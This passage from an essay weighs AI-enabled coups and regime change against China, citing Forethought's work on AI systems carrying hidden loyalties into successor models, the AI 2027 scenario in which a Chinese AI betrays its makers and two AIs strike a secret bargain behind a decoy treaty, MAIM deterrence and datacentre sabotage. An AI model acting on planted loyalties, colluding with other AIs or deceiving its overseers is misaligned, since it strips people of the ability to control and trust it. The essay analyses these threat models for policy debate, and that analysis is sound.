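Americans might lose this protection too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and co-authors, argues that established democracies face the danger Amodei sees in dictatorships, because AI could let their leaders rule without other people's cooperation. A president might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the president, perhaps during a crisis, when nobody has settled whether the systems should put the law or the commander-in-chief first. The head of an AI company could have its models build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on until it reached the systems that run the army. Or a handful of people could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack. They wouldn't need to win over the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions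 when other forces stayed out.

Forethought adds that if AI gives one country extreme dominance over the others, the leaders of a coup there could gain effective control of the rest of the world. If the United States had overthrown the Chinese Communist Party and then had such a coup, whoever seized power in Washington would control China instead.

A programme of regime change abroad would make a coup at home easier. Forethought recommends that developers forbid their models to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties and share powerful capabilities among several independent groups. A government planning to topple foreign rulers would need a model without the ban on helping with coups. It would also want very few people to know what the model could do, which conflicts with the advice to share capabilities. The tools are also much the same abroad and at home: mass persuasion, access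 to police systems and drones that will carry out any order. The government could train the model to act only against foreign states, but protection against a coup at home would then depend largely on who could retrain it.

Forethought thinks that countermeasures could reduce the risk of a coup at home to a very low level if work on them starts early enough. For instance, it wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup. In Selcuk Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson*, Davidson says it is extremely important for democracies to develop advanced AI before authoritarian states do. But he points out that officials today can refuse an illegal order or carry out a doubtful one slowly, while developers could program AI systems for "complete obedience". Whether a democracy that develops advanced AI first remains a democracy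 therefore depends on rules that its leaders would have to accept before they had the power to ignore them.

### What does international law forbid?

Even if the United States did stay democratic, it would need some right to replace another country's government, and existing law gives it none. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the "territorial integrity or political independence" of another state. The recognised exceptions are self-defence and action authorised by the Security Council, where China could veto any action against itself.

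In 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted the Friendly Relations Declaration, which recognises every state's right to choose its political system without interference. The Declaration also forbids states to organise, finance or incite activities aimed at the violent overthrow of another government. It isn't a treaty, but the International Court of Justice drew on it as evidence of binding custom in its Nicaragua judgment of 1986. The Court ruled against the United States for arming and training the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. It held that an intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion over matters that each state may decide freely, including its choice of political system. It also declined to recognise a right to intervene against a country because of its ideology.

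Broadcasting to dissidents is the easiest kind of help to defend under these rules. News, advice and tools for getting around censorship don't coerce a government, because they leave it free to decide what it does. A call to take up arms, though, might break the Declaration's rule on incitement. Amodei's AI coach for dissidents would probably be lawful on this reasoning. But the judges of 1986 didn't have to consider a machine that could talk most of a population into revolt. If almost nobody could resist such a machine, lawyers would have to decide whether its influence still counted as persuasion.

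Sabotaging a government's police systems is harder to defend. It takes away the state's control over its police, and if the purpose is to let protesters bring the government down, it looks like coercion over the political system. A defender could object that coercion means forcing someone to choose differently, which can't happen to a government that doesn't know about the sabotage. That defence seems weak, because the saboteur has taken the choice away altogether. Whether the sabotage also counts as force depends mostly on its effects. Switching off cameras for a night probably wouldn't, but crashing police vehicles might.

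Running a coup is the clearest violation, since it replaces the political system. A bloodless coup might fall outside the Declaration's phrase about violent overthrow, but it would still meet the Court's test of coercion. In AI 2027, drones assist the coup. If a foreign state directed them inside China, that would probably be a use of force as well.

Responsibility for the coup in AI 2027 is difficult to assign. In the Nicaragua case, the Court didn't hold the United States responsible for everything the Contras did, because the evidence didn't show that it had effective control of their operations. The White House could likewise say that it never ordered the coup, much of which is the work of a Chinese AI that has betrayed its makers. But an American AI helped plan the coup, and the President knew about the bargain behind it, so it would be hard to call him a bystander.

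The judgment also shows how little international law can do against a state strong enough to ignore it. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Wright's test measures whether a country obeys such law when nobody can force it to, as is the case for any hegemon.

### Does sovereignty protect a government nobody chose?

A defender of regime change can accept all of this and still argue that the law protects the wrong party. The right to choose a political system belongs to a people, and a government that has never let them choose can't claim that right on their behalf. On this view, sovereignty protects the Chinese people from foreign rule but doesn't protect the Communist Party from the Chinese people or anyone who helps them.

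The philosopher Michael Walzer resisted this conclusion in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Following John Stuart Mill, he argued that a people has to win its freedom by its own efforts. Outsiders may step in to stop massacre or enslavement, but not to end ordinary tyranny. This position assumes that a people who want freedom badly enough have some chance of getting it. If loyal AI police could put down every revolt, the people would have no chance, and telling them to free themselves would be pointless.

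That is a good argument for disabling the AI police but a much weaker one for a coup, because once the police systems fail, people can decide for themselves whether to bring down the government and what to replace it with. So the moral argument may permit some sabotage that the law forbids, but it doesn't permit the puppet state that Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 discuss in their bargain, since the Chinese people wouldn't have chosen that government either. A ruler having no right to govern doesn't give anyone else that right. American voters couldn't grant the right to govern China even if they had known about the plan, and in AI 2027 they see only the decoy treaty.

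### What do people in China say?

The Chinese government holds that none of this is a matter for outsiders. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposes using AI for "intervening in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order". It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion and spread disinformation. Its objection to intervention is broader than the rule in the Nicaragua judgment because it doesn't require coercion, and Beijing could easily apply it to an AI that coached dissidents.

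Other parts of the Initiative concern who may build AI. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) quotes its call for equal rights to develop the technology regardless of a country's "size, strength or social system". The Initiative also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, which is roughly how Amodei's coalition of democracies would look from Beijing. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned at a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

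These positions suit the Party, since a ban on interference protects its own rule as well as China's independence. Beijing doesn't always keep to them. In 2023 Meta traced a large covert influence campaign, aimed at the United States and Taiwan among others, to people linked to Chinese law enforcement. But the Nicaragua judgment supports Beijing's view that a foreign-run coup is illegal.

Chinese scholarship offers a standard less tied to the Party's interests. In *Ancient Chinese Thought, Modern Chinese Power* (2011), Yan Xuetong, a political scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, revives the ancient philosopher Xunzi's distinction between three kinds of power. A humane authority leads because others find its conduct just. A hegemon is less admirable but keeps its word to its allies, and a tyrant relies on force and trickery. Yan was writing about states in general, not AI, but a power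 that took over China behind a decoy treaty would be a tyrant in Xunzi's terms, whatever kind of government it installed.

Ordinary Chinese readers had little chance to discuss the coup when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. They could open its website without getting around the censors, but Chinese-language coverage in the first days mostly left out the politically sensitive parts. Sina Finance and The Paper, two mainstream outlets, carried the same article, whose summary of the timeline omitted everything about China. A video on Bilibili covered most of the Chinese plot but skipped the 2030 protests. One blogger described the Chinese AI's betrayal, using a nickname for China, but left out the slowdown ending. Writers and editors probably censored themselves, though outsiders can't rule out official instructions.

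The liveliest discussion was on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, where a thread drew more than 155,000 views. Many commenters thought the scenario was biased against China, and some wanted their government to take a harder line with the United States. Most other posts reached very few people. The only full Chinese translation to turn up in those days, apparently by Google's Gemini model, had 105 views.

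## Would the attempt provoke sabotage or war?

A government that expects a foreign superintelligence to overthrow it has a reason to act before that superintelligence exists. The closest historical parallel is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

### The nuclear monopoly

Some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to use America's atomic monopoly before it ended. Russell wanted the West to press Moscow to accept international control of atomic energy, and he thought war might be necessary if Moscow kept refusing. When newspapers reported a November 1948 speech of his as a call to attack, he protested that they had misrepresented him. In a 1959 BBC interview, he said he had hoped the Soviets would give way, but that nobody can make such a threat unless they are ready to carry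 it out.

John von Neumann went further and wanted to attack. His best-known remark is second-hand. According to his 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, he asked why, if America was going to bomb the Soviets tomorrow, it shouldn't do so today. The obituary dates the remark to 1950, when the monopoly was already over.

In April 1950, officials under Paul Nitze completed NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy for President Truman. They rejected preventive war, which is war begun when no attack is imminent, to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. They doubted it would work, because a first atomic strike probably wouldn't make Moscow surrender and the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that a military victory would do little to win the ideological contest. They wanted the Soviet system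 to change, but preferred that forces inside Soviet society change it.

Scott Alexander attributes American restraint to scruples, but NSC-68 suggests that doubts about the result also mattered. A superintelligence that could topple a government without killing anyone would weaken both reasons for holding back. Alexander points out in his Astral Codex Ten post that the rival can foresee this. If America were on course to get superintelligence three months before China, Chinese leaders might have to choose between giving up and doing something drastic, such as striking American datacentres. At best, he thinks, both sides would see the danger early enough to make a deal. A bloodless method could therefore make war more likely, because the leading state would be more tempted to use it and the rival would have more reason to strike first.

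Kokotajlo contrasted AI with nuclear weapons in a July 2026 podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up. He thinks that under current conditions a country's AIs would more likely than not turn on it, while its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to destroy it by accident. He also said superintelligence would be extremely effective in a domestic power struggle, where a president can't do much with a nuclear arsenal. Both points give Americans reasons to want a deal with China, but they wouldn't reassure the Chinese government, since an American AI that escaped its owners would threaten China too.

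### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on these fears. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. According to MAIM, rivals will sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence.

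The argument begins with a state that hands its AI research over to AIs, hoping to progress too fast for anyone to match. Its rivals expect that if the state keeps control of the result, it will be able to disarm or overthrow them, and that if it loses control, the AI may kill everyone. They therefore have a strong motive to stop the project. They could have spies corrupt a training run, hack a datacentre's power supply or cooling, or bomb the building. A large datacentre is hard to hide or protect, and it costs far more to build than to disable. The first state knows this, so it expects to lose its investment and doesn't make the attempt.

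Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. They want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly which actions would provoke which responses, and by building datacentres far from cities. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, although it did so as part of its conflict with the United States and not to stop an AI project.

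Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security under President Obama, has since raised the possibility of attacking a rival that is behind. He wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. According to the Chinese-language site 华侨网 (2026), Stokes's options for keeping China from reaching AGI first range from diplomacy to preventive strikes on datacentres. He wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. The arms analyst William Hartung replied that attacking datacentres because of what China might or might not do with them would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers.

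Critics of MAIM doubt that a rival would know when to act. A missile launch is easy to see, but AI improves gradually, and much of the improvement comes from better algorithms, which satellites can't photograph. A government might strike over a false alarm or notice the danger too late. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect espionage to reduce this uncertainty, because AI companies are poor at keeping secrets, and they propose inspections to settle ambiguous cases. Their theory also doesn't require a rival to spot the exact moment, as long as the leading state expects to be caught.

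This answer explains why a cautious leader would hold back better than it explains why a frightened rival would wait. The less a government can see of what its rival is doing, the earlier it may feel it has to strike. Stokes also concedes that for decades American intelligence agencies haven't been organised to steal technological secrets, so Washington may learn less from espionage than the theory requires.

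### When sabotage pays

An example with invented numbers shows why a government might choose sabotage. Suppose the government values its survival at 100 and thinks that a rival's AI lead will end its rule with probability *p*. If it waits, its expected loss is 100*p*. Sabotage brings an expected loss of 20, mainly because of the risk of retaliation, but removes the threat half the time. The total expected loss with sabotage is therefore 20 + 50*p*, which is less than 100*p* when *p* is above 0.4.

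Now suppose that *p* is 0.6, but that the rival can bring it down to 0.3 with a credible promise not to interfere in the country's politics. The promise reverses the choice:

| Chance that the lead ends its rule | Expected loss if it waits | Expected loss if it sabotages | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 50 | Sabotage |
| 0.3 | 30 | 35 | Wait |

The choice also depends on how much the government expects to lose from sabotage. If retaliation were so likely or so severe that the expected loss was 50 or more, sabotage would never be worthwhile, however frightened the government was. A bloodless method of overthrow makes sabotage more attractive, because it makes the leader more likely to act, which raises *p*, without increasing the expected loss from sabotage.

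The leading state would promise restraint before it had superintelligence and would have to keep that promise afterwards, when nobody could punish it for breaking its word. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon identified this kind of problem as one reason rational states go to war. A declining state may fight now because it can't rely on a rising one to be restrained later. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference has this weakness, and an American president also can't bind the next one. Muammar Gaddafi's fate is a discouraging precedent for Beijing. He gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him. Chinese officials can also read *AI 2027*, which depicts a peace treaty used as a decoy.

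As long as the stronger state can overthrow the weaker one at will, the weaker state has no good reason to feel safe. The promise would be easier to believe if the weaker state kept some way to enforce it, such as nuclear forces that the superintelligence couldn't disable or a comparable AI of its own. But then the stronger state wouldn't have a decisive strategic advantage.

### Why racing may defeat itself

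Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from what advocates of an AI race already believe. These advocates think that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a rival will treat the project as a threat to its existence and may attack. In their view, the racing state could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways:

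- The rival might not have realised what superintelligence means. But then it isn't racing, and there is no need to race against it.
- The racing state might hide its project. This is unlikely, because the project would need so much power, equipment and staff.
- The rival might think it could still win. That requires a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

Good security can stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the research, but this gives them more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict.

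They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

That hopeful result depends on both states wanting safety more than dominance. A government that wants its rival gone may value winning alone at more than 10. If so, it will race whatever the other side does, and its rival, knowing this, will race as well. The President in AI 2027 has such preferences when he chooses "We win, they lose" over a compromise. So an ambition to change other governments can prevent a deal that two states motivated only by fear could have made, and even the suspicion of such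 an ambition may be enough to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman think that Amodei's public hope for an "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia clear reason to worry.

Belief in a decisive lead also seems to change how officials want to act. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that the research institute RAND ran on how the American government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

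### Planning to impose one's will

AI researchers had a similar argument about what a single laboratory should do. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote that someone would have to use an aligned AI for a "pivotal act", a large task that stops other people from building an unaligned AI that destroys the world. As a stand-in for whatever the real act would be, he gave the example of destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. More broadly, the term means a single action by one group with powerful AI that permanently changes the world's strategic situation. The coup in AI 2027 might count, although Yudkowsky's aim was to prevent extinction, not to spread democracy.

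Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that such a plan does damage long before anyone acts on it. If a laboratory plans to force its will on others, they have good reason to distrust it. They become less willing to cooperate with it on safety and more eager to build powerful AI of their own, which speeds up the race the plan was meant to end. Critch wanted many institutions, including governments, to share in making the world safe. His objection is more serious when a state makes the plan, because its rivals have armies and spies as well as research budgets.

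Those who favour pivotal acts reply that waiting can also be disastrous. If a careful group holds back, a careless or cruel one may build the same AI a few months later, and the trust the careful group preserved won't help anyone then. This is a strong argument for stopping a dangerous AI project, but a much weaker one for overthrowing a government. A state that can disable its rival's datacentres, and do so again if the rival rebuilds them, has dealt with the danger and can leave the rival's government in office.

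### Is the lead big enough?

As 华侨网 reports, Stokes cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the United States is only months ahead of China in advanced AI models. He also warns that China might make a sudden breakthrough in robotics.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what a country is supposed to lead in. A country with the best model still needs minerals, factories and engineers to build drones, and another country might use AI more widely. China may also have a different goal from the one Americans assume. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and aren't aiming for AGI.

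If AI keeps improving gradually, a lead of a few months is very unlikely to let a state overthrow the government of a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would require both a sudden leap in capability and a way to defeat the other side's nuclear deterrent. Such a leap may be possible if AIs take over AI research, and then even a few months could matter a great deal. Nobody can tell in advance whether progress will be gradual or sudden. But a rival will act on what it fears, and Bauschard warns that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act is running out. America's lead could therefore provoke an attack even if it were too small to defeat China.

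### Plan A

Plan A, the verified slowdown deal between the United States and China, offers a way to avoid this while leaving both governments in place. Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo and four colleagues proposed it in July 2026 in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, and they describe it as the least bad plan they know of.

Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, explains how the deal is supposed to work without trust. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to datacentres that the other country's inspectors can audit. Larsen and colleagues expect this to find 98.5% of the chips, and calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities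 until the mid-2030s, when they would pause at about the level of top human experts to work on alignment. Alexander thinks China might agree because it shares many American fears and is currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

In the sabotage calculation, Plan A lowers *p* by preventing either side from getting a lead it could use against the other. This is more reliable than a promise, but it means accepting Communist Party rule in China. Around 2040, once everyone is confident that the AIs are aligned, both countries give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while the President and China's leader keep control of policy. Alexander's example is an AI that refuses to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. People who fear permanent autocracy will want to know whether such an AI would also protect the Party from a popular revolt.

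Rodriguez and Cox report that the team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives the individual estimates as 3–15% and adds that the team's analysis gives the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

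Friedman's main criticism is that a shared danger doesn't produce a bargain that both sides can accept. Beijing would find the deal attractive because it offers access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington is most likely to reject it for the same reasons. If America kept a decisive lead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Friedman also objects to the proposal to put Chinese datacentres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each side could easily destroy the other's if the deal broke down. He argues that this could tempt either government to strike first in a crisis. He would begin with narrower steps, such as crisis hotlines and common tests for the most dangerous capabilities. These would be easier to agree on but would do less to stop one side from pulling ahead.

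The team also wrote shorter, less detailed scenarios for other strategies, according to a member's comment on the AI Futures Project announcement. In one of them, Plan B, the United States leads a campaign to slow China's AI programme by sabotaging datacentres and chip factories, and may escalate to military strikes. Although the targets are machines, the attacks might look to the Chinese government much like the start of an attempt to overthrow it. It would have to decide how to respond while they were still going on.
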